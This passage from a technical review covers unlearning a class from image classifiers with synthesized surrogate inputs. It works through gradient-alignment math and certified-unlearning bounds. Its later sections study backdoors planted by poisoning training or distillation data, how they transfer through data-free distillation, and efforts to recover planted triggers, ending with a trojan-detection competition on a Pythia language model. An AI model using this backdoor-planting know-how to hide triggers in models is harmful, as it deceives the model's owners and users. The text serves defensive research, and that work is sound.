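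Stronger priors bring synthesized images much closer to natural ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records how strongly each channel responds across each of 50 photographs of a class. It then optimizes a new image to match the distribution of those responses, rather than to maximize an output.

They compared it with three older methods on ResNet-50 and ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. The table gives the share of images that the visualized network classified correctly and the share that CLIP did. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text, and it was not used to generate the images.

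| Source of the images | ResNet-50, own accuracy | ResNet-50, CLIP accuracy | ViT-L-16, own accuracy | ViT-L-16, CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah and colleagues | 21.30% | 6.73% | 25.30% | 1.67% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 44.33% | 3.93% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.90% | Needs batch normalization | Needs batch normalization |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 99.80% | 68.17% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% | – | 64.78% |

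For the first two methods, even the network used to optimize the images often failed to give the finished image its intended label. By contrast, when Görgün and colleagues optimized DeepInversion images one at a time instead of 64 together, ResNet-50 still classified every image correctly, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 29.90% to 4.73%.

The VITAL paper also maps the activations in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. Images made with the method of Olah and colleagues collapsed to a single point, away from all the real dogs. DeepInversion images fell into the right breeds' clusters, although people could hardly recognize a dog in them, and VITAL's images fell near the centres of the clusters. This is encouraging for DeepInversion, which needs no photographs, but synthesized and real images agree most easily in the second-to-last layer, and the map doesn't show whether they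 agree in the middle layers. VITAL's results are less useful to an owner without truck photographs, because the method needs real examples of the class.

*Feature Accentuation* reran the similarity check itself on Inception-V1, with Pearson correlation in place of Spearman's. Conventional visualizations again did badly. The method that did well starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

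f(x) − λ·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where f is the chosen score, h gives the activations in an early or middle layer, and λ sets how closely the new image must follow the photograph internally. With a moderate λ, the resulting images correlated with photographs of the class even better than those photographs correlated with each other. With λ = 0 the images drifted towards ordinary visualizations, while a very large λ kept the early layers natural but lowered the scores in later ones. The penalty acts directly on activations, so some of this agreement is built in.

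An owner who has the retain set but no truck images could try applying the same method to a photograph of a car, raising its truck score while keeping its early activations natural. It is not known whether the result would activate the same features as real trucks. The method can also insert parts of a school bus into a photograph of an iguana.

Among the methods that start from noise, MACO also seems to improve on the older approach inside the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measures the distance between visualizations and real images of their class in the intermediate layers of two vision transformers and a newer ResNet. In all three models, MACO's visualizations were closer to the real images than those from the method of Olah and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the networks process them the way they process natural images.

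Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input, also narrows the gap between how the network processes synthesized and natural images. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found that photographs and visualizations activated units to more similar degrees, and some photographs activated a unit more strongly than its visualization did. Their small detector, without retraining, still separated the two kinds of image with 99.19% accuracy. An owner usually has to work with the classifier as it is, so the adversarial training would have to happen before anyone requested a deletion.

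Some of the trade-off seems unavoidable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as a choice between probability distributions. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. Among all distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to p in KL divergence is

q(x) = p(x)·e^{β·s(x)} / Z,

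where Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and β grows with the activation demanded. In a two-dimensional toy example, they raised the required average score from 5 to 7. The total variation distance between q and p rose from 0.15 to 0.51, even though q was the best possible choice. Surrogates with moderately high truck scores may therefore be better than ones with extreme scores. Sampling from q requires a model of natural images, though, and their method uses a diffusion model for this.

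### The same question for text

Language models also process optimized inputs differently from ordinary ones. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) tested two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on questions such as which continent an island belongs to. People wrote some of the prompts, and an optimizer found others, either as strings of real tokens (one contained "sequelsStationrough") or as vectors that correspond to no token.

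The optimized prompts worked better than those written by people. The larger model answered correctly 28.8% of the time with prompts written by people, 46.1% with optimized tokens and 58.0% with optimized vectors. But the three types of prompt activated different units in the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store factual associations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. A linear classifier could distinguish any two types using the activations in any layer.

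Among prompts written by people, those that activated similar units tended to give the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60 on the larger model. Between prompts written by people and optimized tokens, the correlation was only 0.13. Optimized vectors overlapped least with ordinary language in the units they activated, which is a reason for caution about methods that train on such vectors without converting them to text. Overlap between prompt types was somewhat higher in the larger model, and Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the gap could narrow with scale, but results from two small models aren't enough to establish that.

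### Where a surrogate-based update may miss

None of these studies removed a capability, so the consequences for unlearning are an inference. If the pattern in Inception-V1 also holds for the ten-class classifier, surrogate trucks optimized only for their label would share active units with real trucks mainly in the last third of the network. An unlearning update on the surrogates would most likely change how the late layers turn features into the answer "truck". Real trucks would still produce much the same activations in the middle layers.

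Such a classifier could score zero on trucks and still separate them from cars internally, in which case it would probably relearn them quickly. The concern is whatever the middle layers still encode about trucks in particular. Leftover units for wheels and windows would not be a failure, because the retrained reference has them too, having learned them from cars.

The mismatch could also harm the other nine classes. If a surrogate strongly activates middle-layer units irrelevant to trucks, the update may change those units, which the network may use to recognize birds or ships. This might partly explain why Min-Max damaged the retained classes so badly. DeepInversion images should pose less of this risk, although the stored statistics they match are not specific to trucks.

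An update computed on synthesized inputs may still remove the capability on natural inputs even if the two activate different units, because both pass through shared weights. Whether it does depends on the gradients, which need a separate analysis.

How the teacher processes an image internally matters less in filtered distillation, because the student learns mostly from the teacher's outputs and has to build its own middle layers. Data-free students reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite training on very unnatural images, which is consistent with this view.

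For in-place methods, an owner who still has some retained photographs can run a partial check before unlearning. The owner synthesizes cars and ships the same way as the trucks, then compares the network's activations on them with its activations on real cars and ships at every layer. If the synthetic cars and ships resemble real ones only near the output, the synthetic trucks probably have the same weakness.

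## Why would an update on an unnatural input change behaviour on natural ones?

Every input to a network passes through the same weights, so a training step that lowers the truck score of a noise image usually changes the truck scores of photographs too. For a small step, a simple formula gives the size and direction of that change.

### The first-order formula

Let f(x; θ) be the truck score that a classifier with weights θ gives to an input x. Its parameter gradient, g(x) = ∇_θ f(x; θ), lists how much the score changes per small change in each weight. To lower the score of a surrogate s, gradient descent takes the step θ ← θ − η·g(s), where η is the step size. A small change δ in the weights changes the score of x by about g(x)·δ, so this step changes it by about

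−η · g(x)·g(s).

The inner product g(x)·g(s) is the alignment between the natural input and the surrogate. The natural score falls if the alignment is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and rises if it is negative. The surrogate's score falls by η‖g(s)‖², so for each point it falls, the natural score falls by g(x)·g(s)/‖g(s)‖² points. This ratio depends on the inputs only through g(x) and g(s), so s does not have to look like x.

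Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the same calculation in *How Hard Can It Be?* to predict how a step on one training example changes the loss on another. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) turns it into a measure for language models called the G-effect. This is the inner product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of a performance metric on either the targeted data or the other data.

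*UIPE* (2025) trained a language model on a target set of facts and a set of related facts, then made it unlearn only the target set. The model also forgot much of the related set, which the paper attributes to the update having a component along the related facts' gradients. Both sets were ordinary text, so the experiment supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about whether it extends to gibberish or noise.

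### An example with two weights

A linear model with weights w = (1, 3) gives an input x the score w·x. The parameter gradient of this score is x, so the alignment is x·s. Suppose the natural truck is x = (1, 0), with a score of 1. The larger weight is on the second feature, which this truck does not have.

Model inversion looks for the s with the highest score, and it needs some limit on the size of s, or the score could grow forever. If the limit is a Euclidean length of 1, the best s points in the same direction as w:

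s = (1, 3)/√10 ≈ (0.316, 0.949), with a score of √10 ≈ 3.16.

The owner then drives this score to zero by minimizing ½(w·s)², which gives the update w ← w − η(w·s)s. These updates move w along s until it has no component in that direction. Since w was parallel to s, the weights become (0, 0), and the natural score also falls to zero.

If the absolute values in s must instead sum to at most 1, inversion sets every entry of s to zero except the one for the feature with the largest weight. The surrogate is then s = (0, 1), with a score of 3. The same procedure now gives w = (1, 0), and the natural score is still 1.

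| Limit on the surrogate | Surrogate | Its score, before → after | Alignment with (1, 0) | Weights after | Natural score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 1 | (0.316, 0.949) | 3.16 → 0 | 0.316 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | (0, 1) | 3 → 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| None, chosen by hand | (−0.5, 1) | 2.5 → 0 | −0.5 | (2, 1) | 2 |

The hand-picked surrogate in the last row also has a high score, but unlearning on it doubles the natural score. An owner without natural inputs could not tell these three cases apart, because in each one the surrogate's score starts high and drops to zero. The limit on s decides the outcome, and it is a very weak prior that was not chosen specifically for trucks.

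The Euclidean result is also less impressive than it looks, because the update removed the natural score by making the model give 0 to every input. In the last layer of a ten-class network, the equivalent would be to set the weights of the truck output to zero, which interferes with the answer "truck" but leaves the underlying features intact.

### Separate paths through a ReLU network

In a deep network, the natural score can survive because photographs and surrogates use different weights. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal and replace a negative one with zero. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat each unit as a gate that is open for some inputs and closed for others. The output is then a sum over all paths p from an input value to the output:

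f(x) = Σ_p x_p · A_p(x) · v_p.

Here x_p is the input value where path p starts, v_p is the product of the weights along the path, and A_p(x) is 1 if every gate on the path is open for x and 0 otherwise. A weight on no open path contributes nothing to the output and has a gradient of zero.

Two hidden units are enough to reproduce the failure in the linear example:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(u₁·x) + a₂·ReLU(u₂·x).

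If real trucks activate only unit 1 and the surrogate activates only unit 2, the surrogate's gradient with respect to a₁ and u₁ is zero, and the trucks' gradient with respect to a₂ and u₂ is zero, so the alignment between the two gradients is zero. Unlearning can then turn off unit 2 completely without changing any real truck's score.

Complete separation is unlikely in an ordinary trained network, but partial separation compounds quickly with depth. According to *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), the number of open paths that two inputs share is the product, over all layers, of the number of units that both inputs activate. Suppose each input activates 50 units in each of three layers. If the inputs have half of these units in common in every layer, they share one eighth of their paths, and if they have a tenth in common, they share one path in a thousand. If they have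 no units in common in even one layer, they share no paths.

The number of shared paths is only a rough guide to alignment. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that the two are directly proportional in extremely wide networks with random weights and fixed gates. In a normal deep network, two different paths can run through the same weight. A photograph and a noise image may activate entirely different units in the first layer but the same unit in the last hidden layer. The weight from that unit to the truck output then affects both. If the truck output has a bias, a constant added to its score, every input shares that too.

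It therefore matters which layers the alignment comes from. The inner product splits into one term per layer,

g(x)·g(s) = Σ_l g_l(x)·g_l(s),

and for the weights of the truck output, the term is the inner product of the two embeddings. In ResNet-18 no embedding has negative entries, so this term cannot be negative for any pair of images, however strange one of them looks. In the layers below, the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found suggests that surrogate and real trucks have little alignment before the last third of the network. A high total alignment may therefore predict a drop in the truck score without much change in the middle layers.

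### What remains after protecting the other classes

The owner also wants to keep the other nine classes, which rules out many updates. Let g_f and g_r now be the gradients of the average loss on the forget set and the retain set. Chen, Niu and colleagues look for an update Δ, no longer than R, that raises the forget loss by at least Q without raising the retain loss:

g_f·Δ ≥ Q, g_r·Δ ≤ 0, ‖Δ‖ ≤ R.

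They prove that no such update exists exactly when

g_r·g_f > √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²).

The condition can be written in terms of c, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When c is positive, a step that doesn't harm the retained classes can achieve at most √(1 − c²) times as much forgetting as the best unrestricted step. The restriction doesn't reduce forgetting at c = 0, but at c = 0.9 only 44% of the effect remains.

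Cosines in real networks can be much higher than that. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares networks before and after grokking, a jump in generalization that sometimes comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Before the jump, the cosine between forget and retain gradients was 0.990 in a convolutional network and 0.999 in a ResNet. By the formula above, a harmless step would keep about 14% of its forgetting effect in the convolutional network and 4.5% in the ResNet. The gradients were closer to perpendicular after grokking, which the paper gives as the reason grokked networks forget more selectively.

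All this holds for real forget data. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a similar result for individual directions in a weight matrix. Where the forgetting and retention gradients conflict, a step that improves forgetting must worsen retention. Among the fixed projections that Cai and colleagues study, the least harmful erases only the directions that distinguish the forgotten class.

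With surrogates, the part of the update that remains after this restriction must also align with real trucks. In the two-weight model, suppose a retained input (0, 1) must keep its score of 3, so only the first weight may change. The surrogate (0, 1) then allows no update. The surrogate (0.316, 0.949) does allow one, and the natural truck's score reaches zero when the surrogate's score has fallen only from 3.16 to 2.85. If the owner continues until the surrogate's score is zero, the weights end at (−9, 3) and the natural truck scores −9, so the surrogate's score is a poor guide to when to stop.

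### A condition for classifier heads

Dehghani and colleagues proved a version of the alignment condition for the classifier's head, as part of their method for relearning a forgotten class without data. They hold the feature extractor fixed and take one gradient step on synthetic embeddings labelled "truck". Let μ_S be the mean of these embeddings and μ_E the mean embedding of real trucks. Their Proposition 1 concerns the margin, the truck score minus the score of some other class j. On real trucks, the step changes the expected margin by

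η·(μ_S·μ_E + r_j).

The margin is therefore certain to grow if μ_S·μ_E > |r_j|. The synthetic embeddings need not resemble real ones in any other respect. The residual r_j comes from a simplification. In the exact calculation, each synthetic embedding s has the weight

q_j(s) = 1 − p_truck(s) + p_j(s),

where p_truck and p_j are the probabilities the model gives to the two classes. Replacing all these weights with 1 produces the plain mean μ_S, and r_j makes up the difference. In one test on CIFAR-10 the weights averaged 1.013, and the simplified and exact expressions agreed on the direction of the change in 88.9% of comparisons.

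Forgetting reverses the step, so the truck margin falls under the same condition. But the simplification suits relearning better than forgetting. Dehghani and colleagues use embeddings with a low truck probability, whereas inversion produces surrogates that the model classifies as trucks with high confidence. For these surrogates, p_truck is close to 1, q_j is close to 0, and r_j cancels most of the main term. The first steps of an update that raises the usual loss on them will therefore barely change the head.

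The exact form is still useful because the weights q_j are never negative. If the embeddings have no negative entries either, as in ResNet-18, any surrogate image that shares active features with real trucks meets the condition. This helps explain why in-place methods reach zero accuracy so easily.

In Min-Max, training on noise labelled "truck" is a relearning step for the head. If the features are non-negative, it should raise the truck margin on real trucks, so any forgetting has to come from the layers below or from the noise images for the other classes. This may partly explain why LeNet got better at recognizing the SVHN digit it was supposed to forget.

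Proposition 1 covers only one step on the head and describes only the average truck. It also leaves out the loss that protects the retained classes. The initial alignment is a poor predictor of the result after many steps. In the audit by Dehghani and colleagues, the alignment was negative for all ten retrained references, yet each still learned to recognize some images of its missing class.

### Guarantees that rely on substitute data

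An owner cannot check any of these alignment conditions directly, because they all involve the gradients or embeddings of the missing trucks. Two methods have a formal guarantee, but both keep the real forget set and replace only the retain set.

They build on the Newton step, which estimates how far the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss moves when some examples disappear. If w* are the trained weights, n is the number of training examples and m the number to forget, the step is

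ŵ = w* + (m/(n − m))·H_r⁻¹·∇L_f(w*).

L_f is the average loss on the forget set. H_r is the Hessian of the retain loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. We can compute the gradient of L_f from the forget set, so H_r is the only missing term.

*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* computes the curvature from a substitute dataset and then hides the resulting error under random noise. If the substitute is as large as the original, the distance between ŵ and the retrained weights is at most

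Δ = Δ₀ + 2mnβ·TV·‖∇L_f(w*)‖ / (nα − mβ)².

Δ₀ is the error the Newton step would make even with the original data, α and β are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, and TV is the total variation distance between the two data distributions. The method adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation σ = (Δ/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where ε and δ set the strictness of the guarantee. In an experiment with artificial data, Δ was 0.02 with the original data and between 0.23 and 0.41 with substitutes, so the substitutes required at least eleven times as much noise.

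Since nobody can measure TV without the original data, the method draws a sample from the trained classifier, using the same kind of Langevin dynamics that some source-free methods use to make surrogates. A second network compares this sample with the substitute data to estimate the KL divergence, which gives an upper bound on TV through TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). On the artificial data, the estimates of Δ came close to the true values (for example, an estimate of 0.21 against a true value of 0.23). But the guarantee depends on the synthesized sample resembling the original photographs, which surrogates usually don't. Without that resemblance, the method calibrates its noise to the wrong distance.

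The paper's default settings weaken the guarantee further because they include δ = 1. The (ε, δ) inequality adds δ to its larger side, and no probability exceeds 1, so with this setting it holds for any two models. The measured results are more informative. The method removed the airplane class of CIFAR-10 from a network simplified to be linear in its weights. Accuracy afterwards was 5.1% on airplanes and 93.5% on the retained data. The network then relearned the class in 132 training iterations, compared with 142 for the retrained reference. That is a good result, but the update used the real airplane photographs.

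Ahmed and colleagues estimate H_r from the model and the forget set, without substitute data. They shift the weights slightly in many random directions and look for the curvature matrix that best explains how the loss changes. This requires the change in the retain loss, which they cannot compute, so they use the change in the forget loss and assume that the two are close. The smaller the gap between them, the tighter the error bound.

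The parts of the loss change that are linear in the shift average out over many random directions, and the estimate tends towards the curvature of the forget set. Using this estimate for the rest of the training data assumes that the two have similar curvature. That is reasonable when the forget set is a random tenth of the photographs, but doubtful when it is a single class, such as trucks.

The experiments used random samples. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 features, the unlearned model matched the retrained one when it forgot 5% of the data. The gap was 2 to 4 percentage points at 10% and 14 to 15 points at 15%. Using 1,000 random shifts instead of 500 nearly closed the gap at 10%. The retrained classifier still labelled 72% of the forgotten photographs correctly, so these tests were about deleting records rather than removing an ability.

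The guarantee applies to linear classifiers with a convex loss. To use the method on ResNet-18, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the last few layers with a linear approximation. The full network's loss is not convex, and with about 11 million weights, its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries.

### When the model alone cannot determine the answer

Even a perfect algorithm can lack the information it needs. Radić and colleagues show this with a learner that classifies points on a line, with negatives on the left and positives on the right. It stores only the position of the leftmost positive example.

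Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 20 and 21, and another has them at 20 and 95. Training on either produces the same model, a threshold of 20. If the example at 20 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 21 on the first dataset and 95 on the second. An unlearning algorithm that receives only the model and the deleted example has the same inputs in both cases, so it must return the same threshold. That threshold will be wrong by at least 37 for one of the datasets.

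Their general theorem covers N datasets that produce the same model but require clearly different models after the same deletion. The algorithm has only one output distribution for all N separate targets, so at least one target gets a probability of at most 1/N. Under an (ε, δ) guarantee, or the related Rényi version they use, this mismatch raises ε to roughly log N in their bound. For hard-margin support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart even when only one example is deleted.

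An algorithm can avoid this problem if the model stores more about its training data. With 1,000 examples on a line of a million positions, the threshold in Radić and colleagues' constructed cases carries about 10 bits about the dataset. To exactly handle any request to delete up to 100 examples, the model would have to carry about 1,000 bits. Ordinary training discards that information because the model can predict without it.

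Surrogate inputs synthesized from the model alone cannot recover information about the original data that the model did not retain. If two datasets gave the same model, they also give the same surrogates. Outside knowledge, such as a substitute dataset or a pre-trained image generator, might help to tell the datasets apart.

The result limits how well unlearning can match a retrained model, which is what the photographer who wants her forty pictures deleted needs. Removing a capability doesn't require that match. If the goal is for the threshold model never to classify anything as positive, moving the threshold past the end of the line works for both datasets, so the algorithm doesn't need information about which one was used. Similarly, an owner who wants a classifier to stop recognizing trucks can accept many different final models, as long as none of them recognizes trucks or relearns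 them unusually fast.

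## Can synthesized inputs remove a planted backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a model during training, along with a trigger that sets it off. Suppose an attacker pastes a small yellow square into some of the ten-class classifier's training photographs and labels them all "truck". The trained classifier classifies ordinary photographs normally but labels any picture with the yellow square "truck".

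Backdoors make a good test because researchers plant them and so know exactly what a method has to remove. Unlike the ability to recognize trucks, a response to the yellow square trigger doesn't overlap with what the network legitimately learns from other classes. Researchers can also withhold the trigger from the method and use it afterwards to check the result.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer:

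ASR = Pr[ f(x + δ) = t ],

where x is an input from another class, δ is the trigger and t is the target class. It is near 1 for a working backdoor and near 0 for a clean model. It needs to be read alongside accuracy on clean inputs, because a ruined classifier can also have a low rate. The measure has another gap, as *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) points out. Features of the backdoor can survive in a model with a very low attack success rate, and an attacker may be able to reactivate them.

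### Surrogates in place of clean photographs

Many removal methods solve some version of

min_θ max_δ (1/n)·Σ_i L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

The inner step searches for a single pattern δ that causes as many mistakes as possible when added to all n images. The outer step then trains the classifier to give the correct labels despite the pattern. If the search finds the yellow square, or a pattern with the same effect, this training removes the backdoor. But the images x_i should be clean photographs of the kind the classifier was trained on, and the owner may not have any.

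Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, tested whether synthesized images can replace clean photographs in backdoor removal. They mostly used GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and a removal method called I-BAU. An earlier system, DeepInspect, had used images optimized pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues also searched the latent space of generators trained on other pictures. Images from their best generator looked almost exactly like real signs, but removal with them left an average attack success rate more than ten times as high as removal with clean photographs, and the rate varied widely between runs.

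Small perturbations flipped the classifier's predictions on these surrogates. The inner search therefore found a weak pattern that happened to fool the classifier on synthetic signs. The outer step removed the classifier's sensitivity to that pattern but left the real trigger working. The sizes of the patterns support this explanation, with an average norm of 41.4 for clean photographs, 35.7 for the most realistic surrogates and 32.2 for those from a simpler generator.

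Their own method, FreD, adds two penalties to the search over latent vectors z:

L_dp = −cos( f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ) ),

L_mp = ‖∇_θ L(f_θ(G(z)), y)‖₁.

L_dp is low when a perturbation δ barely changes the classifier's output on the generated image G(z). FreD keeps updating δ to change that output as much as possible. L_mp is low when the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is small, meaning that a small change in the weights barely affects the loss on the image. Training has already brought this gradient close to zero on real photographs, but it is often larger on surrogates, so fine-tuning on them moves the weights away from what the classifier has learned.

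When Chen and colleagues raised the weight on L_dp from 10 to 1,000, the attack success rate fell from 0.27 to 0.02, with no consistent effect on accuracy. Raising the weight on L_mp over the same range increased accuracy from 0.94 to 0.97 but left the attack success rate between 0.37 and 0.49. They also tested the penalties together, on traffic signs and on a face-recognition model:

| Penalties added to the generator search | Signs, clean accuracy | Signs, attack success | Faces, clean accuracy | Faces, attack success |
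|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.52% | 10.06% | 70.52% | 26.06% |
| L_mp | 92.70% | 8.63% | 72.32% | 3.25% |
| L_dp | 89.32% | 8.25% | 70.61% | 1.63% |
| Both | 94.49% | 5.90% | 83.53% | 2.88% |

On faces, either penalty alone removed most of the backdoor, but only the combination kept accuracy above 80%.

The results also depend heavily on the trigger. WaNet warps the whole image slightly, the L2 invisible attack adds a faint pattern, the Trojan watermark overlays a mark, and the blend attack mixes in a second image. The next table gives each backdoor's attack success rate on traffic signs after removal. Before removal, every rate was at least 0.99.

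| Backdoor | Pixel-optimized images | Generator-based images | FreD | Clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L2 invisible | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Trojan watermark | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Blend | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

On WaNet, the noise-like, pixel-optimized images left the backdoor almost intact and cut clean accuracy from 98% to 17%. On the L2 invisible attack, the same kind of images did as well as clean photographs, with accuracy still at 95%, while the realistic generator images did much worse. So pixel-optimized images can work, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance whether they will. The 0.09 for the watermark is less impressive because accuracy fell to 62%.

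FreD does not always remove a backdoor as well as clean photographs do, and sometimes clean photographs fail too. When Chen and colleagues tried to remove a blend backdoor from the face-recognition model, the attack still succeeded 44% of the time with clean photographs and 52% with FreD.

FreD is also not strictly source-free, because its generator learns from related images, such as Chinese traffic signs in place of German ones. For one CIFAR-10 backdoor, Chen and colleagues trained the generator on four different datasets. The attack success rate after removal was between 0.01 and 0.05 with three of them and 0.24 with Caltech-256, the smallest dataset.

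Surrogates worked much better when combined with a little real data. On one traffic-sign backdoor, the attack success rate was still 1 after I-BAU used one clean photograph per class, but adding 20 surrogates per class reduced it to 0.

### No triggers in the surrogates

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the surrogates contained the trigger. In the ten-class example, if surrogate trucks had a yellow square, training the classifier to label them as trucks would strengthen the backdoor.

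Researchers synthesized 100 traffic sign images per class from models with several kinds of backdoor. A detector that had identified the trigger perfectly on held-out images did not find it in any of the synthesized ones. It still found no triggers after the researchers optimized the images directly towards copies of themselves with the trigger added. Poisoning the generator's training data also had little effect. With 1% or 2% of that data poisoned, none of the synthesized images contained the trigger, and with 50% poisoned, only 2% did.

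Their theoretical explanation concerns generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. At equilibrium, neither can improve by changing its strategy. The theorem states that a generator that can produce images with the trigger cannot be at such an equilibrium, even approximately. But "approximately" here means that neither side could gain more than some ε, which has to be smaller than

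½ · (1/(L√2))^p / Γ(p/2 + 1).

Here p is the length of the latent vector, L is an upper limit on how fast the image changes with that vector, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For p = 100 and L = 1, the bound is below 10⁻⁷⁹. No real training run gets that close to equilibrium, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

Surrogates without triggers are useful as a substitute for clean data, but not for examples of the hidden behaviour. An owner might use the generator to produce images that the classifier labels "truck", hoping to find and unlearn whatever causes that label. A generator trained on ordinary pictures would produce trucks without the yellow squares that trigger the backdoor. Unlearning on them would reduce the classifier's ability to recognize trucks and might well leave the backdoor in place.

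### Backdoors that pass through synthetic data

A generator trained against the classifier itself can produce images much less like ordinary pictures. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, showed that distilling with such images can transfer a backdoor from teacher to student. They planted ten different backdoors in CIFAR-10 teachers and distilled each teacher in several ways. Students trained on 10,000 clean photographs mostly did not acquire the backdoor. With each of three methods that use surrogate data, three to eight of the ten backdoors transferred to the student with an attack success rate above 90%.

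The table compares a generator trained on disagreement, the same kind of game that GKT uses, with clean photographs:

| Trigger | Teacher's attack success | Student, synthetic images | Student, clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 99.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| Trojan watermark | 100% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
| Square in a corner | 97.8% | 37.8% | 9.1% |
| L2 invisible | 100% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

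The backdoor may transfer because a new student doesn't respond to the trigger, so the generator can increase the disagreement between student and teacher by adding it to images. Triggers that spread across the whole image mostly failed to transfer, perhaps because they are harder for the generator to find.

The synthetic images contained no visible trigger, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem. A second method produced clearer images, but its student still learned the watermark backdoor, which had a success rate of 99.0%. The third method used patches cut from a single unrelated picture, with no optimization against the teacher, and the backdoor's success rate in its student was 100%. In that case the backdoor must have passed through the teacher's output probabilities. Hong and colleagues suspect that some unfamiliar inputs activate the same neurons as the trigger, but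 their measurements supported this only for the patches.

Filtered distillation could pass on behaviours that the owner doesn't know to filter. Rejecting every image the teacher classifies as a truck should block many images that activate the yellow-square backdoor, but the student would also lose the truck class. An owner who wants to keep that class needs another way to identify suspicious images.

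Hong and colleagues' defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, uses the fact that a backdoor trigger tends to rely on a few channels in the network, while ordinary recognition depends on many. It shuffles the channels in the teacher's last layers and penalizes images whose predicted class stays the same after shuffling. It also searches for a pattern that changes the student's predictions on most images, then trains the student to ignore it. The complete defence reduced the attack success rate from 96.9% to 0.7% for the grid trigger and from 93.9% to 22.5% for the watermark trigger, while clean accuracy fell by four or five percentage points.

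In a separate test on the grid backdoor, the student's search alone reduced the attack success rate only from 87.8% to 76.2%. Hong and colleagues explain that the trigger was not the pattern with the strongest effect on the student, so the search was less likely to find it. FreD's predecessors failed for much the same reason.

Later work found that a student can learn a backdoor even from a clean teacher. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) did this by poisoning the distillation images with examples that the teacher already assigns to the attacker's class.

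### Do synthesized triggers match planted ones?

To unlearn a backdoor directly, the owner needs a synthesized trigger that affects the network in the same way as the planted one. Some methods can approximate that trigger only if the owner already knows a lot about it. For example, MESA, described in the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), trains a generator to reproduce the attacker's range of triggers, but the owner has to know the trigger's position, approximate size and target class.

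Good clean data doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, an older method that synthesizes a trigger and then unlearns it, on CIFAR-10 with clean photographs. The attack success rate fell to 8.4% for a square patch but was still 31.2% for the L2 invisible attack and 43.4% for Smooth, another trigger designed to be hard to see.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognize planted triggers from synthesized images in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve backdoors (also called trojans) in an ImageNet classifier. Four used a pasted patch, such as a smiley that made the classifier label an image "bullfrog". Four used a visual style, such as jaguar fur, applied to the entire image. The other four used an ordinary object. For example, the classifier labeled photographs containing a fork "cicada".

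For each of nine synthesis methods, 100 people saw its ten best images per backdoor and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. The feature visualization method closest to that of Olah and colleagues was among the worst. The better methods included several that used a pre-trained generator or real image patches, and one that visualized the target class but built its images differently.

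People did best when shown the images from all nine methods together, though not by a statistically significant margin. An owner looking for an unknown backdoor would have a harder task than these participants, because the owner would have no list of eight options and might not know the target class. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors create unusually strong associations, so flaws that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

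*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) reports a better result for image generators. It synthesizes a trigger for a backdoored diffusion model, prunes the channels that respond to it and repairs the model with synthetic data, so it needs no real images. When the method removed these channels from the architecture, the repaired models stopped producing the attacker's image and still made normal pictures. When it only set the channels to zero, the backdoor changed, and the attacker's image appeared even without the trigger.

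### Prompts that work without being the trigger

In language models, searches easily find inputs that produce the hidden output but rarely find the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that measured both. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Competitors received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

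The score for recovering planted triggers was

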